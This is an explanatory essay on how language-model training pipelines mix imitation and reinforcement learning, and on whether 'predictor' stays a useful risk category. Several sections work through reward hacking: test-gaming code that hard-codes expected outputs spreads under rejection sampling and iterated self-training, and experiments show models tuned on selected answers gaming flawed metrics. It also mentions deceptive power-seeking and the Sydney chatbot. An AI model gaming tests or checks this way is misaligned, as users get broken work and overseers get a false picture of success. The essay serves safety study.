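# Training pipelines that mix imitation and reinforcement, and whether "predictor" is still a useful category for AI risk

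## Predictors, reinforced policies and the steps of a training pipeline

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers train such models in two broad ways. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce existing text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model writes text, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Writers on AI risk have often divided systems accordingly into "predictors" and reward-trained agents, and have expected less trouble from the predictors. But current models have usually had both kinds of training, and a reward-trained model may have written much of the text that the next model imitates. Whether "predictor" is still a useful category depends on how the two kinds of training work and where a pipeline combines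 them.

### One sentence under three kinds of training

Take a line that might sit on any arithmetic web page: "What is 17 + 25? The answer is 42." Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole line, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes in the standard form:

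P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that product, averaged over the corpus:

loss = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

Suppose the training text reads "The answer is 42", and the model gives "42" a probability of 0.2. That token adds −ln 0.2, about 1.61, to the loss. Adjusting the network's weights to raise the probability to 0.5 would reduce the token's loss to 0.69, and training consists of many small adjustments in that direction. Truth affects this process only through the statistics of the corpus. If the text had misprinted the number as 43, the same procedure would have raised the probability of "43".

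This first and largest stage, pretraining, produces a base model. A base model continues text, which is different from answering. Given "What is 17 + 25?", it may well produce "What is 18 + 36?", since worksheets look like that. Lambert gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with further questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this problem. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response they want, and train with the same loss as before, but leave out the prompt's tokens. In the running example, only "The answer is 42." now counts toward the loss. This is still imitation learning, because the model learns to give high probability to an existing record.

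Reinforcement learning does without the recorded answer. The developer supplies the question, the model samples answers from its own probabilities, and a reward function turns each answer into a number. The usual name for the model in this role is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Policy-gradient methods then change the weights according to

change in weights ∝ A · ∇ log P(answer | prompt)

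where ∇ log P is the direction that makes this answer more likely and A, the advantage, measures how much better the answer did than usual. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less so.

Suppose the model answers the sum four times and gets 42, the correct answer, once. A program checks each answer and returns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Group relative policy optimisation, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from them. For a similar reason, the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of models, discard training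 questions that their model already solves too often, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier checks the answer. A model that judges answers is also called a verifier. Many tasks have no checkable answer, so for those tasks developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses and use its score instead. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. For two distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is the sum of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs x. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

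The leash exists to limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that it did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them exploited in large-scale training. R1's final stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400.

The verifier scores the whole answer, and that score weights every token in it. If the model begins with "Add the units first" and ends on the correct answer, 42, the opening words become more likely because they led to a correct answer. The next-token loss depends on how well the model predicted each token in the record at that point, regardless of what the token led to.

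### Predictor, reinforced policy, planner

A *predictor* is a model trained only to assign high probability to recorded text, with no reward for the effects of its outputs. A *reinforced policy* is a model whose training raised the probability of its own outputs according to a reward. A base model is a predictor, and remains one after fine-tuning on a fixed set of written answers. One run of RLVR makes it a reinforced policy. The qualifier "reinforced" is needed because, in the textbook sense, any model that yields a distribution over answers is a policy.

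A *planner* is something else again. It considers possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. Faced with the sum, a planner would draft several replies, forecast the verifier's verdict on each, and send the reply with the best forecast. A predictor has no such search built in, and neither does a reinforced policy; both emit tokens with the probabilities that training left them. (A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, can weigh options in words, so the border is less clean than the definitions suggest.)

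A predictor can still be part of a planner. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts what cameras will show, combined with a rule that always picks the action predicted to lead to the most happy humans. The rule may well pick an action that only makes people look happy on camera. They consider this use unsafe and look for other ways to use the same predictor.

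Risk analysts treat predictors as a separate category because imitation and reinforcement select for different behavior. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that reward training and planning find whatever actions raise the score, whereas a model that copies people starts out behaving roughly as people do. Hubinger and colleagues add that prediction is a simple objective, which makes a model comparatively likely to end up only predicting. They judged the careful use of predictors to be the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models.

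### The order of stages, and where reinforced output gets in

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released the data and checkpoints from every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining on 100 billion, then training on a further 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. The version that reasons before answering is then post-trained with SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RLVR, in that order. DPO raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. On a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the larger model's base training took about 47 days and its post-training about nine.

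Midtraining is the least settled of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and posttraining that is shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. The data typically contains more code, mathematics and instruction-style text than pretraining data, mixed with some of the general corpus. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats hearsay that the word comes from an OpenAI job description of mid-2024, and lists using large-scale synthetic data among the stage's purposes. Synthetic data here means text written by another model, which raises the question of what kind of model wrote it.

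Output from a reinforced model can enter a training pipeline as early as pretraining. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. But some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have acquired knowledge from stronger models that way. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so to the extent that the scraped answers came from ChatGPT, the base model was imitating a reinforced policy before DeepSeek had applied any reward.

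Teacher traces are a more deliberate route, in which a developer has a strong model write solutions, including the reasoning, and fine-tunes another model on them. This is a form of distillation, which means training a student model to match a teacher's outputs or token probabilities. Ettinger and colleagues put reasoning traces into Olmo 3's midtraining mix to lay the groundwork for later stages, and use synthetic examples with long traces in SFT. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, developers now use model-written text at every step of post-training, from drafting the prompts to verifying the answers, and it has largely replaced human writing in SFT data. If the teacher has been through RLVR, a student trained on its traces learns to imitate what reward favoured, even though the student's own loss includes no reward.

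A developer can also train a model on its own successes through rejection sampling, which means drawing many outputs, keeping those that a verifier or reward model approves, and fine-tuning on them. The kept outputs follow the success-conditioned distribution, which is the model's own distribution restricted to outputs that earn the reward. Of the four attempts at 17 + 25, only the one ending in 42 would go into the training set, and the next round of SFT would train on it exactly as it would on a line from a textbook.

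DeepSeek trained R1 with two rounds of fine-tuning, each followed by reinforcement learning. It had first trained another model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement alone, directly on the base model. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company then started again with a small SFT set, which included reasoning from R1-Zero that annotators had filtered and corrected. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from the resulting checkpoint, keeping only correct ones. It also used about 200,000 non-reasoning samples, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). The company fine-tuned on the combined set and finished with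 another round of reinforcement learning.

The successive versions scored 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8% on the same examination, and the rise from 74.0% to 78.1% came from an imitation step. A four-point gain doesn't support much of a conclusion, particularly since the new data covered more than mathematics. The same step raised the score on a code-editing benchmark from 25.6% to 44.8%, which DeepSeek-AI credits to the added non-reasoning and code-engineering data. Still, the sequence makes it hard to say which of R1's abilities came from imitation and which from reward.

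The textbook order, SFT and then reinforcement learning, is only a convention. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) moves reinforcement learning earlier, into the middle stage. Several leading recipes of 2026 end with a form of imitation. As Lambert describes them, developers train a group of specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning, then merge their skills into one student through on-policy distillation. In this method, the student generates the text and the teachers score each token. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten.

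### Loss, data source and behaviour

Calling a model trained in a pipeline like these a predictor may describe the loss its developers used, who produced its training data, or what the finished model does. The distinction hardly mattered for a base model trained in 2019 on human web text, but R1 is a predictor in some of these senses and not in others.

The definition above classifies a model as a predictor by its training loss, so anyone with the training code can apply it. A model fine-tuned on 600,000 samples from a reinforced checkpoint counts as a predictor, provided no stage of its own training used a reward. Some methods are still hard to classify. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, thinks DPO usually has more in common with imitation, though it is often classed as RLHF. On-policy distillation is harder still. Lambert explains that recent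 implementations use the gap between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities as the advantage in the policy gradient, which means they use reinforcement learning methods to train the student to match another model's behaviour.

The loss does not depend on who wrote the text. The update from "The answer is 42." is the same whether a schoolteacher wrote the line or a reinforced model did and a verifier picked it from a thousand attempts. The two cases differ in provenance, the record of who or what produced a piece of training data and how it was selected. Byrnes's essay counts pretraining and SFT as imitation, but a footnote considers a case where one company trains a model with RLVR, the model's traces end up on the internet, and a second company fine-tunes on them. Byrnes says this should count as reinforcement learning for the essay's purposes, even though it is structurally imitation.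 Sorting by loss would class the second company's training as imitation. Byrnes's classification is better for judging safety, because the reassuring part of the case for imitation was that the people being copied are not ruthless. Hubinger and colleagues raised a related worry in 2023, that a predictor might end up predicting the output of other AI systems without its users knowing.

Knowing how a model was trained is not enough to tell how it will behave. Hubinger and colleagues list several things a network trained on next-token prediction might be doing internally, from running a loose collection of heuristics to deceptively seeking power. They conclude that someone who knows only that a model was trained to predict cannot safely use it for anything, since it might behave arbitrarily on unfamiliar inputs. They use "predictive model" for one hypothesis, that the trained system works by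 modelling the world and forecasting what the data would show. They can therefore treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way of steering a predictive model, while remaining unsure whether the description still fits after RLHF. If predictors were defined by their training loss, the model would no longer count as one once reinforcement learning began.

A model can behave badly without being trained on rewards. Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was badly misaligned, and Byrnes, relying on a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, says it had been through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Byrnes finds its craziness humanlike, unlike the relentless goal-seeking associated with reward training. Conversely, a small network reinforced only on two-digit sums is a reinforced policy but is practically harmless.

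## Selecting samples by reward and then imitating them

Rejection sampling, which DeepSeek used for R1's second round of fine-tuning, is the simplest way for a reward to shape a model without appearing in its training loss. The reward is used earlier, to choose the training examples. A short calculation shows that fine-tuning on the selected outputs moves the weights in the same direction as a policy gradient.

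### The algorithm

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, set out the method under the name RAFT, for reward-ranked fine-tuning. It has three steps:

1. For each prompt x in a batch, draw n answers from a reference model, usually the current version of the model in training.
2. Score every answer and keep those with the highest reward. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, this normally means the answers that pass.
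3. Fine-tune the model to maximise the sum of log π(y | x) over the kept pairs, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x.

Lambert reports that successful implementations draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, typically at a sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) between 0.7 and 1.0. Without that randomness, the answers would be nearly identical and the verifier would have nothing to choose between.

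When rewards are graded, this method also requires a rule for selecting answers. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Selecting the best answer to each prompt gives five examples, the lowest with a reward of 0.6. Selecting the best five answers overall keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, so some prompts get more weight than others. Prompt weighting accounts for most of the difference between this method and basic reinforcement learning.

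In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from a distribution q by drawing from an easier distribution p and accepting each draw with probability q/(M·p), where M is an upper bound on q/p. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that papers on language models often use the term for best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n samples and can give a different distribution. Keeping every sample that passes a 0/1 verifier is rejection sampling in the statistical sense, because the target q is p conditioned on passing and the acceptance rule reduces to keeping every pass and no failure. Best-of-n with a graded reward has no such fixed target, because its distribution shifts toward higher scores as n grows.

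One round can change a model a good deal. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 2,000 of its own correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a 500-question test set rose from 41.9% to 52.5%, while the same number of human-written solutions raised it only to 45.5%. The only outside information in the self-generated training set was which answers were correct. Some of the gain may come from better formatting, because the scoring required answers in the reference format.

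### Where the reward goes

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the gradients of SFT and reinforcement learning. Both are averages of ∇log π(y | x), the direction in weight space that makes answer y more likely. SFT averages over recorded answers, while reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers, each weighted by its reward.

Fix one prompt x. Let r(y) be 1 if the verifier passes y and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that the model's answer passes:

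p = Σ π(y | x) · r(y)

Reinforcement learning on expected reward tries to raise p, so it needs the gradient of p with respect to the weights. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π,

∇p = Σ π(y | x) · r(y) · ∇log π(y | x)

This is the policy gradient of REINFORCE, the most basic algorithm of the family. In the same notation, the success-conditioned distribution π⁺ is

π⁺(y | x) = π(y | x) · r(y) / p

So π · r equals p · π⁺, and substituting that into the gradient gives

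∇p = p · Σ π⁺(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x)

The sum on the right is the gradient SFT would follow if its training examples came from π⁺, the success-conditioned distribution, and rejection sampling produces exactly such examples. The policy gradient is therefore this SFT gradient multiplied by the success probability p. Dividing both sides by p turns the left side into ∇log p, so REINFORCE follows the gradient of the success probability, while imitating the successful samples follows the gradient of its logarithm. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derived this result, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built a training method, MaxRL, on it.

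If a model answers 17 + 25 four times and gets 42 once, REINFORCE divides the gradient for the correct answer by four, the number of samples, while MaxRL divides it by one, the number of correct answers. Both updates point in the same direction, but MaxRL's is four times as large.

For a single question, changing the learning rate would remove the difference between REINFORCE and imitation. Across many questions the difference matters, because REINFORCE weights each question's likelihood gradient by the model's pass rate. If the model passes one question 90% of the time and another 1%, REINFORCE gives their gradients weights of 0.9 and 0.01, while imitation with equal weight per question gives both a weight of 1.

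Tajwar and colleagues consider the logarithm the more principled objective, and treat ordinary reinforcement learning as its first-order approximation. The basis for this is the expansion

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

whose first term, apart from a constant, is p itself. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, or any other rescaling, to plain p. With a flexible enough model, every version has the same optimum, which puts all the probability on accepted answers. They also note that log p is not naturally a likelihood in the usual statistical sense unless there is exactly one correct answer. Where the verifier would accept many different answers, log p does not measure the probability of any recorded text. It measures the probability of passing the check.

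Under the earlier definitions, a model trained on its own passing answers is a reinforced policy, even though its loss uses the same code as a predictor's.

### How a flaw in the check spreads

Suppose a model working on hard programming problems writes a sound solution 8% of the time, a solution that games the tests 2% of the time (for example, by hard-coding the expected outputs), and a wrong solution 90% of the time. Only the sound and gaming solutions pass the verifier's tests, so the training set consists of these two kinds in a ratio of 8 to 2. A model that fits this set exactly will write sound solutions 80% of the time and gaming ones 20% of the time.

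| Kind of answer | Before training | After, if all gaming passes | After, if the verifier catches half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8% | 80% | 89% |
| Gaming | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Wrong | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Gaming has risen tenfold, although the model was trained only to imitate. Minimizing the imitation loss requires this increase, because a model that gamed less than a fifth of the time would fit the training set worse.

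By Bayes' theorem, selection multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its pass rate divided by the overall pass rate. When every gaming answer passes and the overall pass rate is 10%, gaming becomes ten times as frequent. If the overall pass rate were 1%, the factor would be a hundred, so an undetected exploit spreads fastest on the questions the model finds hardest. In the 10% example, the verifier would have to catch about 92% of gaming answers to keep their share at 2%. If it caught half, their share would still rise more than fivefold.

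The selection does not favour gaming over honest work, since sound answers also rise tenfold and there are still four of them for every gamed one. Gaming becomes common because the wrong answers have been removed. The problem is easy to miss partly because the pass rate rises from 10% to 100% and most of that improvement is real.

Real networks don't fit their training sets exactly, and they generalize to new prompts, so the arithmetic shows only a tendency. Researchers tested this tendency on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Each task's prompt stated an evaluation metric that was easy to game, such as a check for keywords or length. The model wrote 50 answers to each task, a language model scored them on that metric, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the highest-scoring answer to each task.

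A language model then rated how much the tuned model's answers exploited the metric, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating over five training runs went up, even when the prompts used in both sampling and training discouraged the exploit.

Keeping only the highest-reward answer out of every 50 can make a rare behaviour common in the training set. If 2% of a model's answers game the metric, and those answers outscore all others, the chance that at least one appears among 50 samples is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Answers that game the metric would therefore make up nearly two-thirds of the training set.

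The same researchers tried a coding task in which the model saw three test cases, the first of which was always wrong. They selected answers by the number of tests passed. After ordinary fine-tuning on the selected answers, the model more often wrote code that passed all three tests, including the wrong one. Both experiments show that training on selected answers can push a model toward satisfying a flawed check. They provide little evidence about how often real verifiers have such flaws, because the researchers built the flaws in themselves.

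In a variation on the first experiment, the researchers sampled answers under a neutral prompt and selected them by the same gameable metric, but for fine-tuning they added an instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria. Gaming under ordinary prompts then fell below its starting level. The selection method and the loss were the same, but the model had learned to give those answers when told to overfit.

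### One loss for the whole pipeline

If rejection sampling and REINFORCE both amount to imitating a model's successes, a developer could train a model from start to finish with one loss. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, did this. They use the negative log-likelihood throughout, and the stages of training differ only in where the prompt-and-answer pairs come from. Each source has a distribution over prompts and a target, meaning the distribution of text to imitate:

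| Source | Prompts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None | General corpus |
| Midtraining | None | Curated corpus |
| SFT | Instructions | Written demonstrations |
| MaxRL | Task questions, equally weighted | The model's own passing answers |
| REINFORCE | Task questions, weighted by success probability | The model's own passing answers |

MaxRL and REINFORCE have the same target and differ only in how much each question counts, as in the example of the 90% and 1% questions. The framework also allows the passing answers to come from a different model, but then the update is generally no longer the policy gradient of the model being trained.

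Training on graded rewards can also be described as selection followed by imitation. With rewards between 0 and 1, REINFORCE trains the model to imitate its own answers in proportion to their reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) instead extends MaxRL by treating every threshold between 0 and 1 as a separate pass mark and averaging the success-conditioned distributions. An answer with a reward of 0.9 then counts as a success at 90% of the pass marks.

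In the software, every training example is a sequence of tokens with a weight on each token. All tokens in corpus text have a weight of 1. In a demonstration, the prompt tokens have a weight of 0 and the response tokens have a weight of 1. In reinforcement learning, the model writes N answers to a question. Each correct answer gets a weight of 1 divided by the fraction of answers that were correct, and wrong answers get 0.

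The number of samples per question, N, affects how much each question counts in training. A question with pass probability p has an effective weight of 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of the N answers is correct. A question the model passes 10% of the time has a weight of 0.1 with one sample and 0.81 with sixteen. With one sample per question, imitating the correct answers is exactly REINFORCE. As N grows, this method approaches MaxRL with every question weighted equally.

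Song and colleagues' main experiment compares the usual sequence of stages with a mixed schedule. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked logic puzzles, and used reinforcement learning to train it on new puzzles. In the staged version, they trained the model on the worked puzzles in a separate phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the unified version, they mixed the worked puzzles into the last part of pretraining and into the reinforcement learning batches.

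The best staged configuration solved 24.5% of test puzzles on the first attempt and 16.9% of a harder set with larger puzzles. The best unified configurations scored higher on both sets and on puzzles larger than any in training. At intermediate compute budgets, however, staged training was more accurate on the first two sets.

The models differed more in general ability. Before reinforcement learning, the unified models had a loss between 2.537 and 2.540 on held-out general text, almost the same as the 2.537 of a model that had never seen the puzzles. The staged model with the best final accuracy had a loss of 12.36, and the staged model that retained the most general ability had 4.14. These losses suggest that the separate puzzle phase was very harsh, with no general text mixed in to limit forgetting, so the staged models may be a weak baseline for general ability.

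Song and colleagues also trained a model of 757 million parameters on mathematics problems, mixing in varying amounts of web text, code and other midtraining data during reinforcement learning. With a 5% share of such data, the model was about as accurate on the two mathematics benchmarks as one trained in stages (16.9% against 17.0%, and 30.8% against 31.4%). It scored much higher on a science test (65.1% against 53.0%) but lower on a coding benchmark (10.9% against 15.5%). After a further round of reinforcement learning on code, it scored higher than the staged model on the coding benchmark too (25.0% against 22.9%).

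These experiments used MaxRL in both arms and compared when to introduce each kind of data. They do not test whether imitation and reinforcement are equivalent, which is a question of algebra. They bear on whether "predictor" is a useful category because they provide a working system in which one batch can contain both web text and reward-selected model output, trained under one loss. In the mixed runs, developers change the proportions of the mixture and never switch from an imitation loss to a reinforcement loss. The reward affects only which of the model's answers count and by how much.

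Prompt weighting also affected the results. In runs with a 2% share of midtraining data, REINFORCE gave higher accuracy in mathematics, and MaxRL gave a better chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. One would expect this from the algebra, since MaxRL puts more weight on questions the model rarely solves.

### What the equivalence leaves out

Rejection sampling discards failed answers, whereas most reinforcement learning lowers their probability, as with the three wrong answers to 17 + 25. Xiong and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning approach as fine-tuning on the good samples and unlearning the bad ones.

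For fresh samples from the current model, imitating only the passing answers gives the same expected update as also training against the failing ones with negative advantages. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward makes the failing answers' advantages negative but leaves the expected update unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own outputs. Raising the probability of passing answers already lowers the probability of the others, since probabilities sum to one. The negative advantages mainly make the estimate of the update less noisy.

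The two approaches come apart when training continues on samples from an earlier version of the model, as it often does in practice. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, analyse the case where the samples come from a fixed distribution μ and the rewards are positive for passes and negative for failures. With no baseline, the loss that REINFORCE implicitly minimises is

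loss = constant + R⁺ · KL(μ⁺ ‖ π) − R⁻ · KL(μ⁻ ‖ π)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the reward-weighted distributions of passes and failures, and R⁺ and R⁻ are the total amounts of positive and negative reward. The first KL term pulls the model towards the passes and is the imitation loss again. The second pushes it away from the failures without limit, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of a failed answer approaches zero. Without safeguards, the model eventually degenerates. This does not happen with fresh samples, because an answer that has become very unlikely is rarely sampled, and so is rarely pushed down further.

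Dropping failed samples makes training stable, but it wastes the computation used to generate them, and hard problems may leave few successful samples to train on. The model also stays closer to the one that generated the samples, so it needs new samples sooner.

Costello and colleagues argue that little is lost by training only on correct solutions, because a correct and an incorrect solution often differ at only a few steps, and at those steps pushing the wrong token down has the same effect as pushing the right one up. This is only roughly true, because when the choice is between two tokens, the effects are equal only if the model gives both the same probability. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.9, pushing that token up moves the underlying score by 0.1 units, while pushing the wrong one down moves it by 0.9.

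The derivation also holds only until the model is updated. In reinforcement learning, each update uses the current model's distribution of successes, whereas fine-tuning on a stored set keeps the old distribution as its target. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that fine-tuning on the stored set still raises a lower bound on expected reward. The proof rewrites expected reward as an average over the old samples, with each successful sample weighted by u, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and then uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u.

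*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the bound loosens as the trained model diverges from the model that wrote the samples. In the 8/2/90 example, the bound and the true pass rate are both 10% before training. Once the model fits the passing answers exactly, each of them is ten times as likely. The true pass rate is then 100%, but the bound is only 0.1 × (1 + ln 10), or about 33%.

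The fixed target has one advantage for safety. A model that passes every test by gaming it earns the same expected reward as one that passes every test without gaming, or one that passes every test but games a fifth of them. The imitation loss on the stored samples differs between these models, and it is lowest when 80% of answers are legitimate and 20% are gamed. A single round of rejection sampling therefore keeps the mix of passing answers close to what the original model would have produced. Under reinforcement learning, the mix can drift in either direction unless the developer adds a constraint. Repeated rounds of selection come closer to reinforcement learning in this respect, because each round draws its samples from the latest model.

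Some widely used algorithms do not fit the likelihood form exactly. Group relative policy optimisation divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which still fits the form in an idealised analysis because it amounts to another prompt weighting, √(p/(1 − p)). But this algorithm and the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also compare each token's current probability with its probability under the model that wrote the sample, and they clip the update when the ratio moves too far from 1. Many implementations add a KL penalty, which applies to failed answers as well as successful ones. Song and colleagues say that such updates need not correspond to imitating any fixed target, so for a model like R1 the equivalence is approximate.

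## Repeating the selection: iterated self-training

After fine-tuning a model on its own passing answers, a developer can sample new answers from the resulting model, select again and fine-tune again. Every round of this iterated self-training uses the ordinary imitation loss. But from the second round on, the model is imitating answers from a model that selection has already changed, so the effect of a slight bias in the reward can grow large.

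### Expert iteration, STaR and ReST

The method comes from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used it to train a neural network to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. They called it expert iteration. The network, or apprentice, picks a move at once, without looking ahead. The expert is a tree search that runs thousands of simulated games before it chooses. One round has four steps:

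1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of board positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records the moves it prefers.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate those preferences.
4. The search uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to examine first, which makes it a stronger expert for the next round.

A search guided by a trained apprentice beat the unguided search in 97% of games. The final program, which started with no examples of good play, defeated MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, also trains a network on the results of its own searches. The apprentice learns its moves purely by imitating a planner, which improves because the apprentice does.

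Versions for language models usually drop the search. The expert is then just the model plus a check on its answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, applied this to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They put a few worked examples in the prompt and ran this loop:

1. The model writes a rationale (a short reasoning trace) and an answer for each training question.
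2. The developer keeps the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the developer adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a rationale that leads to it.
4. The developer deletes the hints, fine-tunes the original pretrained model on both sets of rationales, and returns to step 1 with the result.

Step 3 is called rationalisation. Without it the loop stalls, because questions the model never solves contribute no training examples. In one example prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The rationale then justifies the cart as the place for grocery items. The hint is removed before training, so the model learns to write such a rationale as if it had found the answer unaided.

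Rationalisation can also be read as a way to sample from the success-conditioned distribution, which is the model's distribution over rationales given that the answer is right. On hard questions, sampling without a hint rarely produces such rationales. A hint makes them easier to produce, but the result is only approximate because a model that already knows the answer may write justifications it would never have reached from the question alone.

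On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly, 68.8% with STaR but no rationalisation, and 72.5% with STaR and rationalisation. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On grade-school mathematics, rationalisation raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

STaR's filter checks only the answer, so on questions with five options a random guess passes one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that commented on the topic without supporting the answer. They also tried sampling at higher temperatures to collect more correct answers, but more of those answers then rested on wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsense. Developers now routinely sample at such temperatures, so the problem may have come more from using a small 2022 model than from the method. Still, any filter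 that checks only the answer risks rewarding bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

ReST, or reinforced self-training, dates from 2023 and relies on a learned model of human preferences, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). Each round begins with a Grow step, in which the model generates a large set of outputs. In the Improve step that follows, the developer fine-tunes the model on the outputs that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold and fine-tunes again on the outputs from the same set that still exceed it. Because generation and training are separate, developers can inspect the data in between, which *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes as a protection against reward hacking.

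*Beyond Human Data* (2023) introduced a simpler variant, ReST-EM, which leaves out human-written examples and restarts from the base model in every round to limit drift. Its reward is either 0 or 1, so every threshold between them selects the same answers, and raising the threshold would have no effect.

### How selection compounds

Suppose each answer y earns a reward r(y) between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps each sampled answer with probability r(y). A model that fits the kept answers exactly will give every answer its old probability times r, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The next round multiplies by r again. After k rounds,

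πₖ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · r(y)ᵏ

where π₀ is the starting model and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the same place. For a reward R and a penalty coefficient β, it maximises

average of R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

and the optimum is known to be π ∝ π₀ · exp(R/β). With R = log r and β = 1/k, the exponential becomes exp(k · log r), which is rᵏ. So k rounds of exact imitation produce the model that reinforcement learning would produce with reward log r and a penalty coefficient of 1/k. Each further round loosens the penalty.

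The coding model from the earlier example again starts with 8% sound solutions, 2% that game the tests and 90% wrong ones, but a graded score now replaces the pass/fail check. Sound solutions earn 0.8, perhaps because one of the tests is faulty. Solutions that game the tests earn 1.0, and wrong ones earn 0.1.

| Rounds | Sound | Gaming | Wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.17 |
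| 1 | 37% | 11% | 52% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 66% | 32% | 1% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 57% | 43% | under 1% | 0.89 |
| 7 | 46% | 54% | under 1% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 30% | 70% | under 1% | 0.94 |

The first three rounds mostly remove wrong answers, and the share of sound ones rises from 8% to 66%. After that, only sound and gaming answers remain. The ratio of gaming to sound answers grows by a factor of 1.25 per round (1.0 divided by 0.8), and gaming answers become the more common kind in round seven. The average reward rises in every round, so a developer who watched only that number would see no sign that gaming answers were overtaking sound ones.

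ReST's rising threshold can produce the same result sooner. At a threshold of 0.5, sound and gaming answers remain in their original ratio of four to one, but at 0.9 only the gaming answers remain.

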